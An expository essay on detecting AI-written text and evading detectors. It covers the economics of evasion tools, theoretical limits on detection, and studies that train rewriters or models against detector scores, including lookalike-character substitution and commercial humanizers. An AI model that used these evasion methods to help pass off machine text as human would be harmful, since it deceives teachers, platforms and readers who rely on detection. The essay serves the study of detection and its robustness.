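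They found more support for the idea that discriminators miss mimics because they have learned too little about mimics. A statistical classifier trained on the walking paths of ants, ant mimics, and ordinary insects and spiders recognised 74% of the mimics as suitable prey, while one trained without the mimics recognised 56%. In a simulation, predators that had to learn by attacking also caught a larger share of mimics when mimics were common. An AI detector trained only on unaltered AI text may likewise miss text that an evader has altered, and it may take longer to learn to recognise a rare method of evasion than a popular one.

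Training a classifier on mimics seemed to make it worse at recognizing ants. It mistook 47% of ants for prey, compared with 3% for the classifier trained without mimics. But the 3% figure understates the second classifier's error rate, because McLean and Herberstein tested it on the same ants they had used to train it.

### Stakes and penalties

A mimic with more to gain can afford to spend more on its disguise. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, modelled recognition as a tug of war in which the mimic, the original and the discriminator all pay to influence the result. At the stable outcome, the chance that the discriminator picks the original is

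original's stake ÷ (original's stake + mimic's stake).

The discriminator is right half the time if the mimic and the original have equal stakes, and a quarter of the time if the mimic has three times as much at stake as the original. The discriminator's own stake doesn't appear in the formula because whenever the discriminator tries harder, the original cuts its effort by the same amount.

This cancellation occurs only if the original is already making an effort to be recognised. Most people do nothing to make their writing recognisably human, so they have no effort to cut, and a detector's owner who invests more should still gain from it. The formula is more relevant to photographers and newsrooms that sign their files, because they might stop signing if platforms' own detectors improved.

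Punishment can also make mimicry risky. In the Bible, Gileadite soldiers at a river crossing asked strangers to say "shibboleth" and killed those who pronounced it "sibboleth". Goodman, Caines and Foley (2023) simulated a milder version in *Shibboleth*, with two groups whose accents lay on a ten-point scale. Outsiders imitated the accent of the original group, which tried to catch them. One setting controlled both how far outsiders could shift their accents and how much variation listeners accepted, and another controlled the penalty for failure. Agents who did well passed their accents on. The team ran each combination of settings 500 times, for 200 generations each.

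The first setting largely decided which group's accents took over, while the penalty for failure made little difference. When outsiders couldn't imitate at all and listeners accepted only their own accent, the odds that one of the original group's accents would take over were 2.57 times chance. Making the penalty ten times as large changed the figure to 2.58. In a version where each encounter also affected everyone else in the two groups, the odds rose to 111 times chance without an increase in the basic penalty. Goodman and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of detection may matter more than the penalty.

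The simulation is weaker evidence about penalties than this suggests. In the basic version, the same setting raised both the penalty for an outsider who failed and the loss for a listener who was fooled, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Raising that setting did favour the original group when its members punished one another for being too tolerant and mimicry was fairly easy. The outsiders also always tried to pass as members, whereas a real student can decide the risk of expulsion is too great and write the essay herself. Because the simulation left out that choice, it can't show how well penalties deter.

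### Signals that are costly only for cheats

If evasion takes a lot of effort or resources, people can put more trust in content that passes as genuine. Biologists long thought that honest signals had to be a burden for honest senders too. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) illustrates this idea, the handicap principle, with the peacock's train. The train takes a lot of resources to grow, so supposedly only a healthy male can grow a good one.

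Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that signals can be honest at no cost to honest senders, even when senders and receivers have conflicting interests. Honesty depends instead on the cost of departing from honest behaviour. They suggested that experiments should measure the cost a cheat would face, not the cost to honest animals. This also explains how people can often trust words, which cost almost nothing to say.

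Suppose a student gains 10 points if she cheats undetected and loses 60 if her teacher catches her. With a 20% chance of detection, cheating loses her 4 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4). If every student reasons this way, nobody cheats and nobody loses points. Someone who looked only at the points students lost would conclude that the penalty had no effect, even though the threat of it kept students honest.

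Now suppose she can check her essay against the detector at home, which cuts the chance of detection to 2%. Cheating then gains her 8.6 points on average (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 60), so the same penalty no longer deters her.

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to a broad class of signalling games. In its models, an honest signal can have no cost or even benefit the sender, as long as exaggerating would cost the sender more than it gained. A camera's cryptographic signature comes close to this, since signing a photograph takes its owner almost no effort and forging the signature is extremely hard. Human-sounding prose is much weaker evidence of a human author, because it has become easy to imitate.

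### What an evader pays

Some costs of evasion arise once, when somebody develops a method, and others arise again with every item.

| Cost | When the evader pays it | How access to a detector can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Mostly once, to develop a method | Tests replace guesswork |
| Computing | Once to train a tool, then a little per item | Fewer wasted training runs |
| Queries | Once for a reusable edit, otherwise per item | Makes queries possible, often free of charge |
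| Distortion | Per item | The evader can stop editing as soon as the flag disappears |
| Legal or disciplinary risk | Per item | Lowers the chance of detection, though query logs may leave evidence |

Distortion matters more to some evaders than to others. A spammer may not mind clumsy sentences, but a student loses marks for them, and a fraudster imitating a company director must still sound convincing.

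### When an evasion tool pays for itself

In a hypothetical case, an evader earns $1 for each item that gets past a detector. A tool that costs $2,000 to build raises the success rate by 10 percentage points and costs 1 cent per item to run. Each item brings in an extra 10 cents on average, or 9 cents after running costs, so the tool pays for itself after about 22,200 items. If access to the detector cuts the building cost to $100, the tool pays for itself after about 1,100 items.

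The result depends heavily on what an item is worth. The table keeps everything else the same.

| Value of one successful item | Average net gain per item | Items needed to repay $2,000 | Items needed to repay $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 (a spam post) | −$0.005 | Never repaid | Never repaid |
| $1 | $0.09 | About 22,200 | About 1,100 |
| $200 (an essay) | $19.99 | About 100 | About 5 |
| $50,000 (a large fraud) | About $5,000 | 1 | 1 |

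A student who writes ten essays a year would need ten years to recover the price of a $2,000 tool but only six months to recover the price of a $100 one, so the cheaper tool could change her decision. The fraudster would pay either price. The spammer wouldn't use even a free tool, because running it costs more than it brings in.

Distortion can have the same effect as a high running cost. Suppose 50% of the $1 items get through without the tool and 60% with it. If the tool's edits make each item worth 15% less, the average return rises only from 50 cents to 51 cents. The running cost uses up the extra cent, so the tool never pays for itself, however little it cost to build.

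Users can split the building cost if the tool is shared. A developer could recover $2,000 by selling it to 200 students for $10 each, and each student would, on average, gain more than $10 from the first essay. The high building cost therefore protects a detector only while too few people want the tool or nobody is willing to share it. If a hobbyist publishes it for free, like the student in Leibowicz and colleagues' scenario, users have no building cost to recover.

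Frequent detector updates can restore some of the cost of evasion. An evader who sends 5,000 of the $1 items a month needs more than four months to recover the $2,000 spent building the tool, so they lose money if an update breaks it every month. If the tool costs only $100, the evader recovers the cost in about a week, and evasion stays profitable despite monthly updates.

### Predictions about cost

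Cost should most restrain casual evaders and those who gain little from evasion. When someone releases a free evasion tool that works, evasion by students and small-scale spammers should rise much more than evasion by well-funded groups, which could already afford their own tools. If casual evasion hardly changes, something other than cost, such as honesty or lack of interest, was probably holding people back.

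Shared evasion tools should remove much of this restraint, but only the part that comes from the work of building a tool. A free tool that damages the content it edits should remain unpopular with people who need good quality. Releasing a detector should also make less difference where a free tool can already evade it without access to it, because evaders there have little building work left to save.

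Finally, the theory predicts that evaders will use the crudest method that works, and that their methods will be crudest where false accusations do the most harm to the people using the detector. Evidence that evaders routinely refine their fakes well beyond what they need to avoid detection, even when doing so is expensive, would count against this prediction.

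## When detection collapses

If the difficulty and expense of mimicry don't stop evaders from improving their fakes, the scores a detector gives to AI content move closer to those it gives to genuine content. Detection can then collapse long before the two kinds of content become identical, especially if the detector's owner allows few false positives.

### What a shrinking gap does

Suppose a detector's scores for human essays form a bell curve, and its scores for AI essays form another of the same width but with a higher average. The gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for a bell curve's width), shows how well the detector separates the two groups. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the owner must set the cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. If the gap is 3 standard deviations, about 75% of AI essays score above the cut-off.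 That share falls to 37% with a gap of 2 and to 9% with a gap of 1.

| Gap, in standard deviations | Detection at 10% false positives | Detection at 1% | Detection at 0.1% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 75% | 46% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 76% | 37% | 14% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 39% | 9% | 2% | 0.76 |
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.50 |

When the gap shrinks from 3 to 2, an owner who tolerates 10% false positives loses a fifth of the detections, while one who tolerates only 0.1% loses 70%. AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.92, so someone who tracks AUROC alone could miss the collapse.

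In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, 100 of them from an AI model, a detector with a 1% false positive rate still wrongly flags 99 human essays, however small the gap is. The share of its flags that are wrong rises from 57% with a gap of 3 to 92% with a gap of 1.

### A limit on every detector

A better detector can widen the gap only if human and AI texts differ in some way that the old detector missed. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much they differ overall. It is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person writes the text and the probability that an AI model does. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

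For example, suppose an essay can open in only three ways and the detector sees nothing but the opening.

| Opening | Share of human essays | Share of AI essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| B | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| C | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, so TV is 0.2. A detector that flags openings B and C catches 70% of AI essays and wrongly flags 50% of human ones. No other rule can widen that 20-point gap, because a detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV.

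Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When TV is 0.2, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Real performance may be much worse than these ceilings. If the two distributions are bell curves with a TV of 0.2, for example, AUROC is 0.64 and the detector catches about 3% of AI texts at that false positive rate. Catching 90% of AI texts with a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that perfect detection is possible only if an AI model could never produce a text that a person might write.

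### Whether AI writing is converging on human writing

The formula is a theorem, but it predicts collapse only if TV falls as AI models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this with four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Nobody can calculate TV over all possible texts, so they sorted the model's tokens into five groups and compared the order of the groups in GPT-2's output and in web text. Larger models had a lower estimated TV at every length they tried. But the sorting discards most of what distinguishes one text from another, so the true TV could be much higher and might not fall in the same way.

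*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and calls detection "a transient phenomenon" that lasts until models come close enough to human writing. It describes this convergence as the goal of training, which fairly describes the first stage, when a model learns to predict human text. But companies then train their chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, which can produce habits that most writers don't have. A more capable chatbot is therefore not necessarily harder to detect. The more serious threat, which Sadasivan and colleagues also consider, is an evader who trains a model to write like a particular group of people.

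### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a low TV for one text needn't prevent detection when there are many texts from the same source, because small differences add up. Unless the two distributions are identical, enough samples bring the best detector's AUROC arbitrarily close to 1. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it.

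In the bell-curve model, averaging the scores of several independent posts widens the gap by the square root of their number. If the gap is 0.5 for a single post, a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches 3% of AI posts. Averaging 16 posts from one account raises the gap to 2, and the detector catches 37% of AI accounts. With 36 posts it catches 75%, and with 64 it catches 95%. If an evader halves the gap per post, the platform needs 144 posts instead of 36 to catch 75%.

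In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple word-counting classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. That gain is suspiciously large, because under the bell-curve model a second text would raise AUROC only to about 0.81. Something else about the paired data may have helped. In another test, paraphrasing lowered a detector's performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect than short ones.

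The reply depends on several conditions:

- All the samples must come from one source, and the detector's user must know that they do. An evader can spread posts over many accounts or mix them with posts written by people.
- The samples must add new evidence. Thirty-six copies of one post reveal no more than a single copy. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to sentences that depend on one another, but then the detector needs more of them.
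- The detector must be close to the best possible one, which knows how likely each source is to produce each text. Real detectors have to estimate this from examples.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two 2023 papers. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as AI text moves closer to human text, and Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how much evidence it takes to detect the remaining difference. A platform that can read an account's whole history therefore has a much better chance of detecting AI text than a teacher with one essay.

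### One essay by an unknown writer

The teacher would have another problem even if AI models stopped improving. Both 2023 papers compare AI text with a single known distribution of human writing, but every student writes differently, and the teacher usually doesn't know how a given student writes. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) showed that if a university promises every student a false positive rate of at most 1%, the detection rate can't exceed 1% plus the TV between AI text and the writing of the student who writes most like AI. If that TV is 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of AI essays.

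A university could instead limit only the average false positive rate, but then false accusations would fall mainly on the students who write most like an AI model. Suppose 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of AI text and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. It must then wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' own essays on average, or about 750 essays if 10,000 students submit one each. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

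Improving the detector cannot remove this limit as long as it analyzes only one essay. Garland suggests collecting drafts, holding oral examinations, or building a profile of each student's writing. With a profile, the teacher can check for an individual signature, as a drongo does with her eggs.

### How much editing hides the source

Evaders can also make AI text harder to distinguish from human text by editing it. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, modelled an editor who replaces each word with some fixed probability and may choose any replacement. They found that once this probability reaches an exact threshold, no detector works, however long the text is. Below the threshold, a suitable detector's errors shrink towards zero as the text grows.

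The three openings can illustrate this if a text is a long series of choices between A, B and C, in the proportions given above. An editor who replaces a random third of the AI model's choices, nearly all with A, gets exactly the human proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%, which leaves nothing to detect. If the editor replaces only a quarter, C still makes up at least 22.5% of the text, against 20% in human writing, so a detector can catch the edited text if it is long enough.

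Access to a detector helps evaders only until their edits reach this threshold. Beyond it, editing without the detector works just as well, though replacing a third of an essay may ruin it.

Some failures that look like collapse come from a detector's design. Many detectors average a score for each word, so a few words that look extremely human can outweigh hundreds that look machine-written. Li and colleagues limited how much any one word could count in favour of a human author. When they replaced 20% of each AI text with human writing at random places, the limit raised the detection rate of one detector, Binoculars, by 27 percentage points at a 5% false positive rate. Gains in other tests were often much smaller.

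### A mimic trained against a discriminator

Engineers have deliberately used the race between mimic and discriminator to make better fakes. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other and compared them to counterfeiters and police. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator sees real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The two take turns learning. The discriminator gets better at telling the images apart, and the generator, like an evader with full access, uses the discriminator's gradient to make images that score as more real.

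For any given generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the score

D(x) = p_real(x) ÷ (p_real(x) + p_fake(x)),

where p_real and p_fake are how often x turns up among real and generated images. If a certain kind of image is three times as common among the real ones, the best score for it is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. The generator can still gain by making more such images. It has nothing left to gain only when every image is equally common in both sets, and then the score is 1/2 everywhere. At that point TV is 0 and the best discriminator is tossing a coin.

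Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this end point if both networks have unlimited capacity, the discriminator reaches its best state after every change to the generator, and the generator changes in small enough steps. These conditions don't hold exactly in practice, since real networks have limited capacity and the discriminator in the paper's experiments took only one learning step per generator step. A generator that trains for too long while the discriminator lags behind may produce nearly the same image repeatedly because that image scores well.

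An evader who trains against a published detector is in this last situation, since the detector never changes. The resulting fakes only have to fool that detector, and may still differ from genuine images in many ways that another detector could find. Beating one detector is therefore much easier than matching genuine content. A detector can also collapse while TV is still high, and retraining can then restore it, but retraining won't help if TV has fallen to nearly zero.

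### Evolving camouflage

Simulated camouflage shows a similar race without gradients. *Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) pits 400 simulated prey, each a patterned disk, against 40 predators, each a small neural network. At every step, the program places three prey on a photograph of a natural scene, such as gravel or leaf litter, and three predators each guess where the most conspicuous one is. If the closest guess lands on a prey, the predator that made the guess eats it, and a new disk combining the two survivors' patterns replaces it. If all three predators miss, every prey survives. A predator may starve if it has succeeded in fewer than 40% of its last 20 hunts.

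The prey never learn why a predator chose one of them, so they adapt from something like a yes-or-no signal. Their patterns still come to blend into the background. The predators start with a general ability to spot objects that stand out and learn to find the particular camouflage around them. Both sides tend to improve, which biologists call Red Queen dynamics, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place.

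In the simulation, detection stays far above chance because prey only need to be less conspicuous than the two beside them, and the predators keep learning. But Reynolds also notes that individual predators tend to die off eventually, probably because the camouflage becomes too good for them or younger predators outcompete them. A detector that stops learning is likely to fail eventually for the same reasons.

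A detector may fall behind even if it learns as fast as the mimic. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) modelled AI agents that pose as victims to get scammers to reveal their bank accounts, while the scammers try to tell them from real victims. When both sides improved at the same pace, the mimics, who are the defenders here, gained more. This result depends on the model's baseline settings.

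### Frozen and retrained detectors

Two recent studies of deepfake detectors compare frozen and retrained versions as new generators appear. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), the frozen version gradually lost accuracy on generators it had not been trained on, and retrained versions did better on the same test files. The retrained versions had already trained on other output from those generators, so the comparison shows how well retraining restores accuracy on known generators, not how well a retrained detector handles new ones.

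Retraining also has drawbacks. A detector trained only on the newest fakes tends to get worse at detecting older ones. *Time to Fake It* (2026) compared updating methods meant to prevent this. The three best ended with an average accuracy of 88% to 93%, while a detector retrained on all the accumulated data stayed near 99%. That approach takes more storage and computing. None of the updating methods reliably improved detection of future generators, and the study found that continual training made the detectors less fair.

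In both studies the generators changed, but nobody adapted the fakes to the detector. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested adaptive attackers. Information operations are covert campaigns, often run by states, that use networks of social media accounts to influence the public. Tian and Rizoiu selected 20 campaigns from Twitter's archive and modelled simulated accounts on 12 of them. Each simulated account chooses the emotion of its next post, whether to post or retweet, and how long to wait. A detector follows the account's history and decides whether to flag the account, pass it or keep watching.

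The static detector learned only from the same 12 archived campaigns. Others trained in alternation with simulated accounts that were learning to evade them. For the full method, Tian and Rizoiu collected accounts from ten such contests and trained a single detector on them, starting with the easiest to catch and ending with the hardest. They then froze four detectors and trained fresh attackers against each for 100 rounds. The attackers could see whether a detector had flagged them, but not its scores or internals. They started from three kinds of behaviour, and the table shows the most successful of the three against each detector.

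| How the detector had trained | Miss rate against the original attacker | Miss rate against the fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|
| On archived campaigns only (static) | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Against one kind of adapting attacker | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Against the whole collection, in random order | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Against the whole collection, easiest first (full method) | 0.16 or less | 0.23 |

The most successful attacker got past the static detector more than half the time after only 14 rounds, but no attacker did so against the full method in 100 rounds. Training against one kind of attacker protected mainly against that kind. The miss rate was 0.31 when the fresh attacker started from the same behaviour and 0.64 when it started from another.

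The result shows that a detector can resist new attackers much longer if it has already trained against many adaptive ones. All four detectors were frozen during the attack, so it doesn't show what happens when an owner keeps retraining after release. The new attackers may also have been easier for the full method to resist than real ones would be, because they resembled the attackers it had trained against and could choose only among the same few actions. Real operators could do things the simulation left out, and they may have more than 100 rounds. The detectors also classified accounts by their behavior, not by whether a text or video came from an AI model.

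Even the full method wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary accounts in the main tests. On a platform where information operations are rare, most of its flags would be wrong. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% would make it miss more of the accounts involved in these operations, though the study doesn't report how many.

The simulation also supports the idea that mimicry involves a trade-off. Accounts that learned to maximise engagement took up the fast, emotional retweeting that the static detector had learned to flag, and became easier to catch. Accounts that pursued both engagement and evasion lost some of their ability to evade.

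### Predictions about collapse

A frozen detector with public weights should fail against evaders who have a reason to attack it, and informed attacks should beat it much more often than blind attacks on the same content. Retraining should then restore much of its accuracy if the fakes exploited its blind spots rather than matching genuine content.

If AI content as a whole is becoming more like genuine content, detection should fall first at the strictest cut-offs, while AUROC is still high. If instead, say, a fifth of evaders adopt a new tool that makes their texts look entirely human, and the other texts stay the same, detection falls by about a fifth at both strict and moderately lenient cut-offs. Comparing results at several false positive rates can therefore help distinguish general convergence from a successful tool that only some people use.

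Private detectors should also lose accuracy as generators and writers change. The static detector in Tian and Rizoiu's study did worse on archived campaigns by unfamiliar states, though none of those campaigns had adapted to it. To test whether a release caused a decline, researchers could track a public detector and a similar private one on the same content over the same months. Only a faster decline in the public detector would point to its release as a cause.

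## AI-text detectors as targets for evasion

A frozen detector with public weights should fail once somebody has a reason to attack it. The text detector OpenAI published in 2019 is a good test of that prediction, because researchers were still training evasion tools against it in 2026.

### OpenAI's GPT-2 detector

In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news and spam. It released the largest in November, together with a detector for GPT-2's text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains both decisions.

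OpenAI built the detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web text. On a test set that was half AI text, it was right about 95% of the time. If it made mistakes equally often on both halves, it wrongly flagged one human text in 20, which is far too many to justify accusing individual writers.

OpenAI knew that the release "can allow adversaries with access to better evade detection" (Solaiman et al.), and it expected a "cat and mouse game" between generation and detection. But when it monitored public forums, it found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 and no sign that anyone was building the tools to do it, so few people had a reason to attack the detector in 2019.

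The detector is now nearly useless on newer AI text, mainly because it learned to recognise a 2019 model, not because of attacks. *AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) tested it because people still downloaded it so often. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 reworded 300 human-written news summaries, and the detector classified every reworded summary as human. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) found that it caught 20% of unaltered AI text at a 1% false positive rate. Nobody had edited the texts in either test to evade detection, so most of this decline would have happened even if the detector had never been released.

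### Training against a detector's scores

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, showed how to train a language model to evade a detector by using the detector's scores. They used Llama 2, a downloadable model with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote two continuations of the same opening words, and the detector scored both. Training then made the model more likely to write the continuation that the detector scored as more human-like and less likely to write the other.

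Training like this can ruin a model, because nonsense may also score as human. The team therefore aimed to maximise

average human-likeness score − β × distance from the original model,

where a larger β keeps the model closer to how it wrote before. In the main experiment, less than a day of training against OpenAI's detector lowered its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63. The model's perplexity on human-written web text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. A separate run shows what happens as the limit loosens.

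| β | AUROC of OpenAI's detector | Perplexity | How often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.84 | 8.7 | – |
| 5 | 0.71 | 8.9 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 9.0 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 11.7 | 41% |

At the loosest setting, the detector usually ranked AI text as more human than text by people, but the writing had got worse. Human readers also judged text from a model trained against Originality, a commercial detector, less favorably than GPT-4 did. They preferred the original model's text 61% of the time.

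Collecting enough scores took fewer than 10,000 queries, which typically cost less than $150 with a commercial detector. In a test on creative writing, two hours of training cut the share of AI texts that Originality caught at a 1% false positive rate from 89% to 32%, and a second round cut it to 23%. AUROC fell only from 0.94 to 0.85 after the first round, which greatly understated the drop in detection.

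Nicks and colleagues also tested whether evasion transferred to detectors not used in training. A model trained against OpenAI's open detector lowered Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69. Training against Originality itself lowered it to 0.62, so the open detector gave attackers about 80% of the benefit of access to the closed one, probably because Originality also uses a model similar to RoBERTa.

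The three other commercial detectors performed about as well as before. Winston's AUROC fell from 0.53 to 0.46, while GPTZero's and Sapling's rose slightly. The paper reports an average reduction of 0.15 across the commercial detectors, but its results table implies about 0.075, nearly all of it from Originality. Evasion also transferred in the other direction. Training on Originality's paid scores lowered the AUROC of OpenAI's detector to 0.64, almost as far as training on OpenAI's detector directly.

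### Four later attacks

Later researchers trained rewriters to paraphrase finished AI text. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used the detector's gradient when its weights were available and trained a stand-in detector when they weren't. David and Gervais trained six rewriters, each on the scores of a different detector. Ranganath and Ramesh trained theirs on the combined scores of two open detectors, one of them OpenAI's. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, June 2026) trained a rewriter on one open detector's scores while requiring the rewritten text to stay close to the original.

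| Attack | Access | Cost | Loss of meaning | Success on unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Full access, or 2,000 queries | Under an hour of training; about $10 in query fees for each kind of text tested on Sapling | Small by word overlap (0.85 to 0.90 out of 1) | Often high, partly because the detectors coped badly with unfamiliar kinds of text |
| David and Gervais | Scores | 16 hours of graphics-processor time per rewriter, plus any query fees | Small by overall similarity (above 0.94 out of 1) | From 4% to 95% of texts passed, depending on the training detector |
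| Ranganath and Ramesh | Scores from two open detectors | About 240,000 scored rewrites, with no query fees | Severe | Two unseen open detectors caught 0.2% and 9% of texts |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores from one open detector | Computing only, with no query fees | Kept to that of ordinary paraphrasing | 10 to 18 points above blind paraphrasing |

Some measures of meaning are stricter than others, and a rewrite can score high on overall similarity even when it changes a claim. Ranganath and Ramesh's rewrites scored 0.90 for overall similarity. But when a language model judged whether the original and the rewrite each implied the other, the average score was only 0.32, compared with 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases. A rewriter based on David and Gervais's method scored 0.83 on the same test.

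### What access to the detector added

Meng and colleagues trained most of the detectors they studied, so they could attack the same ones with different levels of access. With only yes-or-no verdicts on 2,000 texts, their attack was about 90% as successful as with full access. In another version, they made no queries and instead trained a stand-in detector on 12,000 texts of the same kind as the original's training data. This attack worked nearly as well as one using the real weights. Hiding the weights therefore protected these detectors very little, and an owner might gain more by keeping the training data secret.

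Each of these detectors was trained on a single collection of texts, which probably made it easy to imitate. The attack was less effective against the commercial detectors Sapling and Scribbr. They missed at most 3% of the AI texts before the attack and between 45% and 79% afterwards, depending on the detector and the kind of text. The team paid Sapling for the queries and collected Scribbr's results from its free web page. Scribbr has since switched to stronger detectors.

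Wang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of informed and blind attacks, because both kinds of rewriting stayed about equally close to the original text. They trained their rewriter on the MAGE detector, an open classifier that comes with a set of test texts also called MAGE.

| Detector | Unaltered AI text that passed | After blind paraphrasing | After training on the MAGE detector |
|---|---|---|---|
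| MAGE (used in training) | 1% | 3% | 73% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 32% | 47% | 58% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% |

Access to a detector made it much easier to evade MAGE, which paraphrasing without that access hardly affected. Most of the evasion of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT required no detector access.

In Ranganath and Ramesh's experiment, four open detectors caught an average of 45% of unaltered AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. They caught 28% after blind paraphrasing and 2.4% after the trained rewriter was used. Some of that last drop came from rewrites that lost meaning, so it overstates how much access to the detectors would help a student whose essay must stay on topic. Replacing letters with lookalike characters, which requires no access, lowered detection to 3.4%, though a detector can filter out such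 characters. A rewriter trained only on OpenAI's detector lowered detection to 20%, not far below the 28% for blind paraphrasing.

An open detector is therefore a poor guide to closed ones unless they work alike, as David and Gervais's results show especially clearly. The table shows how many AI texts got past the commercial detectors in their study (GPTZero, Originality, Sapling and Winston), excluding whichever one the rewriter had trained on.

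| What the rewriter trained on | Average share of AI texts that passed the other commercial detectors |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 10% |
| No detector (DIPPER, a public paraphrasing model) | 47% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector (open) | 4% |
| HelloSimpleAI's detector (open) | 27% |
| Sapling (commercial) | 50% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 81% |
| Winston (commercial) | 84% |
| Originality (commercial) | 95% |

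Training on OpenAI's detector was worse for evasion than no training. That detector already passed every unaltered text, so its scores provided little training signal. The commercial companies did far more to expose one another's detectors to evasion, by selling scores to anyone who would pay. In this study, keeping the weights private while selling detailed scores protected almost none of them.

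Free detector weights do save an evader money and trouble. Ranganath and Ramesh's training required about 240,000 scores (10,000 texts, eight rewrites of each, three times over). At the half a cent per text that Meng and colleagues paid Sapling, that would cost about $1,200, and the company might notice. A limit of 20 checks a day would be a bigger obstacle, since 240,000 checks would take 100 accounts four months. But the same limit would delay the 2,000-query attack by only ten days if the attacker had ten accounts. Once trained, Ranganath and Ramesh's rewriter runs without querying a detector, so its users leave no trace in the detector's logs.

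### A detector company attacks its own product

The best counter-evidence comes from Pangram Labs, which sells a detector. In *DAMAGE*, three of its staff (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) trained a detector on a wide range of AI text, including the output of commercial rewriting tools, and then built a rewriter to evade it. They collected rewritten essays that the detector had missed and fine-tuned GPT-4o to make similar changes. When they ran 2,000 new AI essays through this rewriter, the detector still caught 93.2% at its normal cut-off and all of them at a looser one with a 5% false positive rate.

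The company has an obvious interest in this result, and its attack was milder than the others. The rewriter was trained on successful examples but didn't receive a score for each new attempt, and the team ran only one round, although Nicks and colleagues had got noticeably further with a second. Still, the attackers had unlimited access to the detector and a much more capable model than the academic teams used, but their essays mostly failed to evade it. GPT-4o also judged the rewritten essays more fluent than the originals only 14% of the time. A detector trained on many kinds of rewriting seems much harder to beat than OpenAI's, which was trained only on GPT-2's raw output.

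### Commercial humanizers

A humanizer is an online tool that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. When Masrour and colleagues examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers, two of the four most popular writing assistants in OpenAI's store for customised chatbots were humanizers. Some of the 19 tools produced good prose, while others inserted invented citations or rows of question marks. At a 5% false positive rate, GPTZero caught 99.7% of AI-written academic texts before humanizing and 60% afterwards. Pangram's new detector caught 98%, but the company concentrated on the tools that wrote best, so the figure may not apply to the rest.

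If humanizer companies test their products on public detectors, releasing a detector helps even customers who never use one. Masrour and colleagues write that their attack resembles how real humanizers are trained, but offer no evidence. Some humanizers may be much simpler. When the team asked a popular one for its hidden instructions, it replied that it should paraphrase the user's text in a conversational tone. A chatbot can invent such an answer, but if this one was accurate, the tool was an ordinary language model with a short prompt. Some companies may also have their own detectors. QuillBot, for example, offers both a paraphraser and an AI detector.

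Detectors can still do very well on unaltered AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 from recent AI models, and both classified all 400 correctly. With only 200 human texts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

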